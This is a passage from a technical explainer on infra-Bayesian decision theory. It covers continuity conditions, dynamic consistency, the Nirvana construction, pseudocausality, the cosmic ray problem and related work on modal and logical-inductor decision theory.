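The theorem also requires continuity, which limits how much a change of policy in the distant future can affect what happens now. The distance between two policies is γᵗ, where t is the first time at which they differ and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so policies that first differ at a late time are close. Two sets of distributions are close if every member of each set is close to some member of the other, with differences at late times counting for little. A belief function is continuous if it assigns close sets to close policies.

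Appel illustrates the condition with Newcomb's problem repeated over infinitely many rounds. The condition allows a predictor who fills the box only if she predicts that the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds. If the agent changes its plan for round 1,000,000, nothing changes before about round 999,900. But the condition forbids a predictor who fills the box only for agents who will one-box forever. An agent who would two-box only in round 1,000,000 would then face an empty box from the first round, although its policy is extremely close to one-boxing forever. A predictor may still consider the whole policy, as long as the influence of later parts shrinks toward zero.

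An optimal policy exists if the belief function is continuous and the utility function gives little weight to the distant future. There is a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Because the agent has finitely many actions at each step, a subsequence of these policies agrees on more and more of the initial steps and so converges to a limit policy. Under the two conditions, the value of the limit policy is the limit of the subsequence's values, which is the supremum, so the limit policy is optimal.

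Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box in every round, but only for agents who will someday walk away from both boxes. An agent that walks away once and otherwise takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 in every round but one. Suppose the agent averages its rewards over all rounds, giving the first round a weight of 10% and each later round 90% of the weight of the one before. Walking away in the first round is then worth $900,900, after 10 rounds about $966,097, and after 50 rounds about $1,000,484. Waiting longer is always better, but an agent that never walks away gets only $1,000 per round.

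Continuity is enough to ensure that an optimal policy exists, but it also excludes some games that have one. For example, it excludes the game in which the predictor rewards only those who one-box forever, where the best policy is to one-box forever.

The theorem on updateless choice also requires the environments in S to be continuous in a uniform way. For any margin, however small, there must be a single time after which changes of policy affect the present by less than that margin in every environment. Any finite set of continuous environments meets this requirement, but an infinite set of predictors who look one round ahead, two rounds ahead and so on does not, even though each of them is continuous.

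### Agreement before and after an observation

A second theorem from 2020 shows that the agent does not come to regret its plan as it learns more. Suppose two policies differ only in what they prescribe after the agent has observed a particular history h. According to the dynamic consistency theorem, the agent ranks them the same way before and after observing h. The proof relies on the identity

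V(π) = c + k × V_h(π)

where V_h(π) is the value of π after the update, and k is positive whenever the update is defined. The numbers c and k depend on what the agent does in situations other than h, but not on what it does after h.

This works because the update keeps track of the utility the agent expected from histories that did not happen. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the coin has landed tails. For the policy of paying, the update keeps the probability of 0.5 on "tails, pay, −$100" and records the $5,000 of expected utility from heads. The total is 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950. For the policy of refusing, both terms are zero, so the agent still wants to pay.

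To update in this way, the agent must know what it would have done in situations that did not arise. Appel describes this as a theoretical gold standard that real agents do not meet. The theorem holds for causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind over another.

### What a state of the world contains

In 2021, Appel gave a new account of the three kinds of belief. An agent might begin with beliefs about the world as a whole, without singling out its own policy, and then work out what they imply for each policy it could adopt. The kind of belief function it ends up with depends on what a complete state of the world contains:

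| Beliefs | State of the world | How the agent obtains its beliefs about a policy | How the policy affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | A policy and a history compatible with it | Condition on having that policy | Things in the world can respond to the policy itself |
| Pseudocausal | A history | Condition on the history being compatible with the policy | Actions make some histories impossible |
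| Causal | A deterministic environment | Let the policy interact with the environment | The environment responds to actions |

A deterministic environment is an ordinary environment without randomness. Appel proved that each of these state spaces can represent every belief function of the corresponding kind. Conversely, beliefs over each state space always yield a belief function of that kind, after rescaling where necessary.

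The full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem shows why it matters whether a state includes a policy as well as a history. In the acausal version, one state combines the policy "two-box on full, two-box on empty" with the history "empty, two-box, $1,000". An agent considering the policy "one-box on full, two-box on empty" can ignore this state because it contains a different policy. If the state contains only the history, the agent can't ignore it, and the empty box is possible again.

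A deterministic environment specifies a history and also what would happen if the agent acted differently. But it fixes the first observation before the agent acts, so whether the agent sees a full box or an empty one cannot depend on what it would do next.

Different beliefs about deterministic environments can lead an agent to expect the same observations. Suppose the agent can take action 1 or 2, and then makes observation 1 or 2 with equal probability. The agent might believe that the observation is fixed in advance, with a 50% chance of each. Or it might believe that the observation is equally likely to match its action or be the opposite. Both beliefs imply the same probabilities for every policy. Appel therefore tests for causality by collecting all the distributions over deterministic environments that agree with the agent's beliefs about every policy. The belief function is causal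 if letting each policy interact with these environments recovers all of the belief function's original distributions.

The difference also appears when the agent models the world as a hidden state that changes after each action. If every step leads to an ordinary set of distributions over the next state and observation, the beliefs are causal. Beliefs that are acausal and not pseudocausal also require the agent to adjust the initial state to match its policy before the first step. A pseudocausal model needs no such adjustment, but if its hidden state is a history, it must specify what happens when the agent takes an action not in that history.

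## How a reward for refuting the prediction enforces the condition

In XOR blackmail, the chance of receiving the letter depends on the agent's policy, and no ordinary environment behaves that way. Kosoy and Appel nonetheless express such beliefs with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction that someone might make about the agent. They add an imaginary outcome of maximal utility, called Nirvana, which the agent receives if it acts against the prediction. Because the agent judges each policy by its worst case, it can usually ignore environments in which it would reach Nirvana, and it chooses as if the prediction were correct.

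### The construction

The starting point is a policy-dependent environment, which gives each observation o a probability e(o | past, π). The construction has four steps:

1. For each policy σ that the agent might have, fix σ as the prediction. The result, e_σ(o | past) = e(o | past, σ), is an ordinary environment, because it responds to the agent's actions but not to the agent's real policy.
2. Add a rule to each environment: if the agent ever takes an action that σ does not prescribe, it goes to Nirvana and the history ends.
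3. Collect these environments in one set, without assigning them probabilities.
4. Score each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set.

In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there are two environments:

| Agent's policy | Prediction fixed as "one-box" | Prediction fixed as "two-box" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
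| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In each environment, box B is already full or empty when the agent chooses, as causal decision theorists insist. The agent still one-boxes, because each policy has its worst case in a different environment.

Kosoy and Appel describe the worst case as the choice of an imagined adversary, Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst environment for it. Murphy picks the environment with the correct prediction, because that keeps the agent out of Nirvana. Murphy stands for the minimum in V(π), and the agent need not believe that an adversary exists.

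If Nirvana has infinite utility, the construction leads directly to pseudocausality. Let P be the distribution that results when the agent follows σ in the environment built on σ. Suppose the agent instead follows another policy π in the same environment. If π conflicts with some history in the support of P, the agent has a positive chance of reaching Nirvana. Its expected utility is then infinite, so this environment cannot be the worst case. If π agrees with every history in the support, the agent never reaches Nirvana and the resulting distribution is again P. The agent must therefore take P into account under π exactly when P fits π.

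The construction also explains why the theory treats randomising as an action. Each σ prescribes a definite action, so an agent that randomised privately between two actions would contradict every σ with nonzero probability, and every environment would then look infinitely good.

### XOR blackmail with missing probability

The series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* scores outcomes by their loss, which cannot be below 0, so Nirvana does not have to be a separate outcome. The model omits any branch in which the agent contradicts the prediction, so that branch adds nothing to the expected loss. The remaining measure may total less than one, and the shortfall is the probability of a contradiction.

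In XOR blackmail, the loss is 0 for losing nothing, 0.001 for losing $1,000 and 1 for losing $1,000,000. With a 1% chance of termites, the four combinations of policy and prediction give the following results:

| Agent's policy | Predicted policy | Branches that remain | Probability lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 99%: letter, pay, −$1,000; 1%: no letter, −$1,000,000 | 0% | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 |
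| Pay | Refuse | 99%: no letter, $0 | 1% | 0.99 × 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 99%: no letter, $0; 1%: letter, refuse, −$1,000,000 | 0% | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Refuse | Pay | 1%: no letter, −$1,000,000 | 99% | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

Suppose the agent would pay but the predictor expects it to refuse. If the house has no termites, the predictor sends no letter and the agent loses nothing. If it has termites, she sends the letter, the agent pays, and the model deletes this 1% branch. Now suppose the agent would refuse but the predictor expects it to pay. If the house has no termites, the predictor sends the letter, the agent refuses, and the model deletes this 99% branch, leaving only the branch with termites and no letter.

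The greatest expected loss, in millions of dollars, is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses. For an agent that refuses, the wrong prediction gives the same expected loss as the correct one. The construction therefore requires only that wrong predictions be no worse for the agent than correct ones.

Formally, the agent's beliefs about each policy form a supracontribution, which is a closed, convex set of measures with total mass at most one. If the set contains a measure, it also contains every smaller measure. For the policy of paying, the set contains the measures in the first two rows, their mixtures, and every measure smaller than any of these. Including the smaller measures doesn't change any decision, because removing probability can never raise an expected loss.

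In a supracontribution, a distribution can be possible to a degree, which is the largest factor p, up to 1, for which p times the distribution belongs to the set. Under the policy of paying, "certainly no letter, $0" is possible to degree 0.99, because the second row assigns 0.99 to that outcome and no measure in the set assigns it more. In an ordinary set of distributions, the degree can only be 0 or 1.

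### Counterfactual mugging

The same series scales the losses in counterfactual mugging so that gaining $10,000 on heads counts as a loss of 0, losing $100 on tails counts as 1, and getting nothing counts as 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Predicted policy | Tails | Heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Pay | Refuse | Contradiction | $0 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 |
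| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | 0.990 |
| Refuse | Pay | Contradiction | +$10,000 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

The greatest expected loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays. The correct prediction gives the greatest loss in both cases, but only by a small margin for paying. If the prediction is wrong, an agent that pays does not get the prize, and the deleted tails branch only just makes up for that.

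A biased coin can make the wrong prediction the worst case. Suppose tails comes up only 40% of the time. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.4 if Omega predicts it correctly and 0.6 × 0.990 = 0.594 if Omega expects it to refuse. The agent therefore undervalues paying, though it still pays because refusing has an expected loss of 0.990. If Nirvana had infinite utility, the 40% chance of refuting Omega would be enough to rule out the wrong prediction.

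### Infinite reward or a reward of 1

In the noisy version of the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem, the size of the reward can also affect the choice. Suppose the predictor always fills the box for agents who would one-box on seeing it full, and mistakenly fills it 1% of the time for agents who would two-box. The policy "one-box on full, two-box on empty" earns $1,000,000, while always two-boxing earns $11,000 on average.

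Let the loss be 0 for the largest prize, $1,001,000, and about 0.999 for $1,000. If the predictor wrongly expects the first policy to two-box on full, the agent finds an empty box 99% of the time and refutes her in the other 1%, for a loss of 0. Its expected loss is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. An agent that always two-boxes, and is correctly predicted to do so, also finds an empty box 99% of the time. In the other 1%, it takes both full boxes, also for a loss of 0. The two policies therefore tie in a single game, although the first earns about 90 times as much as the second. With infinite utility for Nirvana, the tie disappears and the agent plans to one-box on seeing a full box.

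Infinite utility is thus the more powerful choice, because any positive chance of refuting the prediction is then enough. It fails only when the agent has no such chance, as with a perfect predictor in this game. But it has several drawbacks.

If an agent averages over several hypotheses, a very unlikely one can determine which policy it chooses. If a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1% gives some policy infinite value, that policy's average is infinite too, whatever the other hypotheses imply. If Nirvana instead has utility 1, this hypothesis can contribute at most 0.001 to the average. The 2020 theory guards against infinite values by requiring every policy to have at least one possible distribution that gives Nirvana probability zero.

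Nirvana also complicates updating and mixing hypotheses. The agent keeps a record of the utility it expected in histories that did not happen. If one of those histories led to Nirvana, the recorded utility would be infinite, so the update must first discard any measure that gives such a history positive probability. To mix hypotheses, Appel removes Nirvana from each one, mixes them, and then adds Nirvana back.

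Infinite utility also makes the agent's evaluation discontinuous. In the noisy game, suppose the chance of the box being full by mistake shrinks from 1% to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. The value of refuting a wrong prediction stays infinite as long as that chance is above zero, but at zero the agent gets only $1,000.

A bounded reward avoids these infinities and fits better with the theory of learning, but the chance of refutation must be large enough to make up for the damage a wrong prediction can do. For a policy π and a distribution P that is possible under the predicted policy σ, this means

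Σ P(h)U(h) + P(h ∉ C(π)) ≥ V(π)

where the sum runs over the histories compatible with π. The left side is the expected utility of an agent with policy π when the predictor expects σ. It keeps its ordinary utility where the two policies agree and receives 1 where it refutes the prediction. The right side is its worst case when the prediction is correct.

In 2021, Appel adopted this inequality as the definition of pseudocausality for a reward of 1, and required it to hold for every utility function with values between 0 and 1. This is stricter than the 2020 condition. XOR blackmail satisfies the inequality with its actual payoffs, but not with every allowed set of payoffs. Suppose "no letter, $0" had utility 0 and every other outcome had utility 1. An agent that pays would then have an expected utility of 1 if the predictor expected it to pay, but only 0.01 if she expected it to refuse. A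 graded version of the condition, x-pseudocausality, describes how the required chance of refutation depends on the harm.

A value of 1 for Nirvana can mean that reaching it makes the total utility of the whole history 1, or that the agent receives a reward of 1 in every later round. In the second version, late refutations are worth little. If each round has 90% of the weight of the one before, the rounds after the first 50 carry only about 0.5% of the total weight, so the reward does little to rule out a predictor whose mistake appears only then. The first version avoids this problem but makes utility discontinuous, because a history that reaches Nirvana after a million rounds has utility 1 even if a nearly identical history that never reaches it has utility 0.

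### Translating between kinds of belief

Appel proved in 2020 that the construction works for all pseudocausal beliefs, using the original definition and infinite utility. Adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal belief function in a suitable way produces a causal one, and removing every distribution that gives Nirvana a positive probability then recovers the original beliefs exactly. Conversely, removing these distributions from any causal belief function leaves a pseudocausal one. Pseudocausal beliefs are therefore causal beliefs with every case in which the agent might reach Nirvana ignored.

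A theorem from 2021 gives a simpler translation that also works for a reward of 1. It represents each history h by deterministic environments that "defend" it. While the agent's actions match h, the environment produces the next observation in h or sends the agent to Nirvana early. If the agent departs from h, the environment sends it to Nirvana permanently.

Suppose an agent with policy π faces environments that defend h. If h is compatible with π, the worst case is that h plays out in full, with utility U(h), because early Nirvana could only help the agent. If h is not compatible with π, the agent is certain to reach Nirvana and gets utility 1. The value of π in the translated problem is therefore

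V_N(π) = min { Σ P(h)U(h) + P(h ∉ C(π)) : P ∈ Θ(σ), for any policy σ }

where the sum again runs over the histories compatible with π. When σ = π, every history in the support of P is compatible with π, and the lowest value is V(π). By the inequality for a reward of 1, no other σ can give a lower value. Hence V_N(π) = V(π), and the translation leaves every policy's worst-case expected utility unchanged.

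The new belief function is causal because Nirvana is now an ordinary observation and each action leads to an ordinary set of distributions over what comes next. Appel thinks this improves the chances of finding a usable algorithm, since problems in causal form are much more restricted in structure.

The same translation can be applied to acausal beliefs, but it may change them. It lets the predictor expect any policy σ while the agent follows π, and gives the agent the Nirvana reward if it refutes the prediction. The result is always pseudocausal. Because the correct prediction is still one of the options, a policy's value cannot rise, but it may fall, as the value of "one-box on full, two-box on empty" does in the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor.

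### Whether Nirvana is an arbitrary device

People don't expect to be rewarded for surprising a predictor, and critics have called this reward, Nirvana, an artificial addition that makes the theory give the desired answers. Appel conceded in a later comment that it had first looked like a "weird hack that happens to work". According to the 2021 account, however, the reward follows from how an agent with sets of distributions should handle contradictions.

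Each new piece of information rules out some distributions, so the worst case either improves or stays the same. A contradiction rules out all of them. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, or 1 if utilities cannot exceed 1. A contradiction therefore has the highest possible utility, which is also the utility of Nirvana.

The same value emerges from conditioning, the process by which an agent restricts its beliefs to cases in which some event happens. Suppose the agent considers two distributions possible. One gives the event a probability of 20%, the other gives it 80%, and both imply an average utility of 0.5 if it happens. To compare them, the agent must decide how much utility to credit for the cases it excludes:

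| Utility credited to excluded cases | Distribution with 20% | Distribution with 80% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

If excluded cases count as 0, the worst case comes from the distribution that made the event unlikely. This is backwards, because that distribution is the poorer guide to what happens when the event occurs. Counting them as 1 makes the worst case come from the distribution that made the event likely. Appel proved that this is equivalent to treating every excluded case as a contradiction. With a single distribution, the choice between 0 and 1 doesn't affect decisions, because it adds the same constant to every option, so the question does not come up in ordinary Bayesian theory.

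When a pseudocausal agent conditions its beliefs on compatibility with a policy, it treats every incompatible history as a contradiction and assigns it maximal utility. Nirvana therefore follows from the conditioning and does not have to be added separately.

This reply depends on a distinction between policies and observations. After an observation, the agent assigns the histories that did not happen their actual utility. If it assigned them a utility of 1 instead, its earlier and later judgements would no longer agree. Appel justifies the distinction by arguing that an agent still cares about other branches its policy could have led to, but stops caring about what would have happened if it had chosen another policy. That is a reasonable view of choice, but it is an additional assumption.

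The sign of the reward also depends on the decision rule. Kosoy agrees that in Newcomb's problem, an agent that judged policies by their best case would choose the same way if a wrong prediction had a utility of minus infinity. That penalty would be useless with worst-case evaluation, because the worst case of every policy would be a wrong prediction and all policies would look equally bad. The reward is therefore meant to make the decision rule disregard predictions that the agent could prove wrong, and does not represent how pleasant it is to refute a predictor.

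The result differs from evidential decision theory with wrong predictions given probability zero, though some readers have suggested the two are the same. They agree on Newcomb's problem, and on XOR blackmail if the evidential theorist chooses a policy before the letter arrives, since refusing has the lower expected loss. They differ in the full-dependent transparent game with a perfect predictor. An evidential theorist who chose a policy in advance and gave wrong predictions probability zero would expect a full box after choosing to one-box on full. Nirvana removes only the wrong predictions that the agent has a chance to refute, so the empty box remains possible.

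Critics also object that the construction gives back only what its user puts in. This objection is harder to answer. The first step needs a rule e(o | past, σ) that specifies what happens for each prediction σ, so the user must already know, for example, that the prediction affects the letter but not the termites. Deriving Nirvana from contradictions explains the reward but does not supply this rule.

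## Why the agent's belief must leave its own choice open

In Appel's 2021 account, an agent can derive its beliefs about each policy from its beliefs about the world, including itself. It conditions on having that policy and assigns the excluded cases a utility of 1, the value of Nirvana. This works only if the original beliefs leave open which policy the agent will follow. If the agent is already nearly certain of its policy, it may choose an action mainly because it expected not to take it.

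### The cosmic ray problem

The difficulty first came up as an objection to evidential decision theory. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

She should obviously take the $100. But suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Then in nearly every case where she takes the $100, a ray has struck, and she ends up $900 poorer. If she is an evidential agent, she therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

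Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Taking $100 looks worse to the agent than taking $1 if it implies more than a 9.9% chance of a ray, since $100 − 0.099 × $1,000 = $1. This happens if she thinks there is less than about a 1 in 110,000 chance that she will choose the $100 of her own accord. If she thinks the chance is higher, she takes the $100. Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks she is to take the $100, even though the payoffs stay the same. Causal and functional decision theorists ignore the correlation between taking the $100 and being hit by a ray, so they take the $100.

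In Appel's version, the agent chooses between a left path with utility 0.4 and a right path with utility 0.5. A cosmic ray would corrupt the agent's later decisions and reduce the utility to 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and it associates going right with a cosmic ray.

### Three ways to describe the agent's beliefs

Let P be a distribution over what the agent does and what happens to it. After conditioning on an action a, the value under P is

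P(a) × E_P[U | a] + (1 − P(a)) × 1

The first term covers the cases in which the agent takes the action, and the second gives full utility to the cases in which it does not. If the set contains several distributions, the agent uses the lowest value. Appel works through three sets:

| Set | Distributions | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution | 99.9% left without a ray, 0.1% right with a ray | 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 | Right |
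| Two certain distributions | Certainly left without a ray; certainly right with a ray | Lower of 0.4 and 1 = 0.4 | Lower of 1 and 0 = 0 | Left |
| Two noisy distributions | 99.9% left without a ray, 0.1% right with a ray; 99.9% right without a ray, 0.1% left with a ray | Lower of 0.4006 and 0.999 = 0.4006 | Lower of 0.999 and 0.5005 = 0.5005 | Right |

The two certain distributions describe an agent that is free to choose but causes a ray by going right. Going left is correct under that assumption.

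In the two noisy distributions, the agent is free to choose, but a ray has a 0.1% chance of reversing its decision, whichever path it picks. The expected utility is 0.3996 if it decides to go left and 0.4995 if it decides to go right. Conditioning adds 0.001 to each figure, so the agent still ranks the paths correctly and goes right.

The single distribution describes an agent that will almost certainly go left, and it includes going right only as the result of a ray. An evidential agent would divide by the probability of each action, get 0.4 for left and 0 for right, and go left. The infra-Bayesian agent does not divide, so it values going right at 0.999, all of which comes from the 99.9% of cases in which it would have gone left. It therefore goes right and avoids the evidential agent's mistake, but its calculation never uses the right path's utility of 0.5, and it would make the same choice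 if the right path always led to disaster.

To choose which set to use, someone has to decide whether going right causes rays or merely tends to accompany them. The statement that the agent nearly always goes left, and goes right only when a ray strikes, does not determine this.

### Why low probability makes an action attractive

The mistake is easier to see in terms of the loss, L = 1 − U. The value of an action under P is then

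1 − P(a) × E_P[L | a]

With a single distribution, the agent picks the action with the smallest product of probability and expected loss. For the two paths, the products are 0.999 × 0.6 = 0.5994 for left and 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for right. A low probability shrinks an action's losses in this calculation, even though an action's probability should not affect whether it is a good choice.

Appel illustrates the danger with an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't. Suppose launching has a loss of 1, holding back has a loss of 0.1, and the agent gives launching a 5% chance. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for launching and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for holding back. The agent picks the lower number, so it launches.

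With a set of distributions, the agent uses the largest product of probability and loss for each action. If some distribution makes the action certain, the action's loss under that distribution counts in full. But if no distribution gives the action a probability above p, its value cannot fall below 1 − p, however bad the results. For each policy, the set should therefore contain a distribution that gives that policy a high probability. Otherwise the reward for defying the prediction can dominate the choice.

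A distribution can matter even if it makes a policy fairly unlikely. In another of Appel's examples, one distribution makes a policy certain and gives it a utility of 0.8, while another gives it a 30% chance and a utility of 0.1. The policy's values under the two distributions are 0.8 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, so the agent uses the second, more pessimistic one.

The simplest way to meet the requirement is to label each distribution the agent considers possible under a policy with that policy, and collect all the labeled distributions in one set. Each distribution assigns probability 1 to a single policy, but the set as a whole leaves open which policy the agent will follow. Conditioning on a policy recovers the agent's original beliefs under that policy.

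Appel turns this into an exact test by deriving the agent's beliefs about each policy from its beliefs about the world, then recombining them with complete uncertainty about the policy. The original beliefs pass if this reproduces them. The two certain distributions pass, and the single distribution fails. The two noisy distributions also fail, though only by 0.001, because neither makes it quite certain which way the agent will go.

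That small margin becomes decisive if Nirvana has infinite utility, because conditioning then discards every distribution that gives the action a probability below 1. Neither noisy distribution makes either action certain, so both actions have infinite value and the agent cannot rank them. The problem disappears if the model records which path the agent decides to take and treats the ray's interference as a later event.

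The danger is smaller when a state of the world contains only a history, not a policy, because one history can fit many policies, so conditioning excludes fewer cases. But an action is still attractive if every distribution makes it improbable.

Appel argues that an agent can reasonably be this uncertain about its own behaviour, strange as that may seem, because it can look up its own prediction, think further, and then act differently. The part of the agent that makes predictions therefore faces something like an opponent with more computing power, and sets of distributions are meant to represent this sort of uncertainty.

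### The same difficulty in other theories

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the probability of each outcome given that action, which is undefined if the action has probability zero. An agent that is certain it will take $1 therefore cannot evaluate taking $100. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing in 1977 that extreme enough beliefs about itself can make such an agent do anything. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent doesn't take.

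One remedy is to require the agent to give every option some positive probability. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) adopts this requirement and calls it "imperfect knowledge". It makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that it doesn't solve the main problem. If the agent takes the better action only when something has gone wrong, conditioning on that action still means conditioning on the malfunction.

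Hoang also proves a limit on what such an agent can achieve. Suppose there are n boxes, and a predictor knows the probability the agent gives to choosing each one. The predictor puts a reward in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n and leaves the others empty. The agent can work out which box holds the reward, but by its own estimate it has at least a 1 − 1/n chance of choosing an empty one. With ten boxes, that chance is at least 90%. The proof relies on the agent having an exact probability for each of its choices.

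Modal decision theory, also known as proof-based decision theory, has the agent choose by proving statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this utility". Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains how this can go wrong when one action has utility 5 and the other has utility 10:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes 5. It follows that the agent does not take 10.
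2. The statement "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is then provable too, because a conditional with a false first half is true.
3. If the agent knows that it would find this proof before the correct one, it can show that it would compare 5 with 0 and take 5.
4. The agent has now shown that if there is a proof that it takes 5, it takes 5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, this is enough to prove outright that it takes 5.

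In Vladimir Nesov's remedy, the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If the agent's axioms prove only true statements, it never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. This strategy is known as "playing chicken with the universe".

The agent can get the same result by assigning infinite utility, or the highest possible utility, to any action it provably won't take. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a simple class of agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, no other search order guarantees the best choice. Appel regards modal decision theory as a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework, which would explain the resemblance to Nirvana. But the modal rule requires a proof that the agent won't take the action, while the infra-Bayesian reward grows gradually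 as the action becomes less likely.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the strategy, because the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself and might remove the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule can also mislead the agent. Suppose one action has utility 5, and a second has utility 10, or 0 if there is a proof that the agent won't take it. No such proof exists, so the second action is better. But a modal agent using standard arithmetic considers the second action only in imaginary cases where such a proof exists and the rule makes the agent take the action anyway. It therefore expects 0 from the second action and chooses the first, much as the evidential agent settles for $1 because it fears a ray.

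Logical-inductor decision theory uses an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what the agent will do. The probabilities come from a simulated market in which simple programs bet on the statements. Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. A program can bet that a good action would turn out badly and never lose money, because the agent avoids the action and the bet is never settled.

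The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes an action regardless of its expected utility. In one form, it takes any action it is sufficiently certain it won't take. *Musings on Exploration* compares this with the modal rule, which has a similar effect without an explicit exploration step.

Garrabrant notes that exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, even if the chance of a bad action is small. An action taken at random may also have different results from the same action taken by choice. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent, the opponent cannot anticipate a random defection, so defecting looks better than it would be as a deliberate policy.

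*density zero exploration* considers letting the rate of exploration fall towards zero. This limits the harm from exploring if actions have only short-term effects, but not if a single mistake can do lasting damage. Exploration must also be frequent enough to outweigh other causes of the action. Suppose the agent explores by taking the $100 once in a billion decisions, while a ray makes it do so once in a million. If it otherwise always takes $1, then rays cause 99.9% of the cases where it takes $100, and the $100 still looks like a bad choice.

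### Whether the agent will do whatever it least expects

The infra-Bayesian agent does not explore at random, but if it is rewarded for refuting predictions, it may still take a harmful action just because that action seemed unlikely.

Appel replies that an agent normally averages over several hypotheses, and one that rules out an action has only limited influence. Return to the nuclear example, and suppose the agent gives a weight of 10% to a hypothesis on which it will certainly hold back. The other 90% goes to a hypothesis that leaves the choice open and predicts disaster if it launches:

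| Action | Hypothesis that rules out launching (10%) | Hypothesis that leaves the choice open (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hold back | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The agent holds back, because with these payoffs it would launch only if it gave more than 90% weight to the hypothesis that rules out launching. This protection depends on the reward being bounded.

If the agent takes an action that a hypothesis made improbable, that hypothesis loses credibility. This is a sensible way to correct a mistaken belief about oneself when the action is harmless, such as taking an unfamiliar path, but the correction comes too late when the action is launching a missile. The reply therefore depends on the agent giving enough weight, before it acts, to hypotheses that leave its choice open and describe the consequences correctly.

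## x-Pseudocausality, how likely a misprediction must be to be exposed

When Nirvana has a utility of only 1, the chance of refuting a wrong prediction must be large enough to make up for the harm the prediction does. Appel (2021) measures this trade-off with a graded condition called x-pseudocausality.

### Wrong predictions must do no harm

The starting point is the 2021 inequality, under which a wrong prediction never leaves the agent worse off than a correct one. For a predicted policy σ, an actual policy π and any P ∈ Θ(σ), it requires

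Σ P(h)U(h) + P(h ∉ C(π)) ≥ V(π)

where the sum runs over the histories compatible with π.

This is a strong demand because it covers every utility function U with values between 0 and 1. Suppose each policy leads to one known distribution, P_σ or P_π. Pick any history h compatible with π, and let U be 0 for h and 1 for every other history. The left side is then 1 − P_σ(h) and the right side is 1 − P_π(h), so the inequality requires

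P_σ(h) ≤ P_π(h)

The condition must also hold with the two policies swapped, so P_σ and P_π must agree on every history compatible with both. This is Kosoy's formal causality. Formal causality also implies the 2021 condition, so the two are equivalent for problems of this kind. The 2021 condition therefore excludes counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, which both satisfy the 2020 condition.

### The graded condition

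Appel's weaker version caps the utility function at a number x, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. A belief function is x-pseudocausal if, for all σ, π, P ∈ Θ(σ) and U as before,

Σ P(h)U(h) + P(h ∉ C(π)) ≥ min { E_Q[min(U, x)] : Q ∈ Θ(π) }

The cap lowers only the right side, the value of a correct prediction. When x is 1, the cap has no effect. A smaller x makes the condition easier to satisfy.

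XOR blackmail fails the uncapped inequality when "no letter, $0" has utility 0 and every other outcome has utility 1. With these payoffs, an agent that pays gets 0.01 instead of 1 if the prediction is wrong. A cap of 0.01 lowers the right side to 0.01, so the inequality holds. With a cap of 0.02, it still fails.

If each set Θ(π) consists of ordinary probability distributions, the condition has an equivalent form that doesn't mention utility. For all σ, π and P ∈ Θ(σ),

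P(h ∉ C(π)) ≥ x × min { d(P, Q) : Q ∈ Θ(π) }

The left side is the probability that the agent exposes the wrong prediction. On the right, d(P, Q) is the total variation distance, which measures how much the wrong prediction changes what happens:

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|

The distance d(P, Q) is the amount of probability on which the distributions P and Q do not overlap. The distance between a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time is 0.2. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions with no history in common have distance 1. The distance is also the largest difference in expected utility that any utility function with values between 0 and 1 can produce. For utilities between 0 and x, the largest difference is x × d(P, Q), which is why x appears as a multiplier.

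### Why the two forms are equivalent

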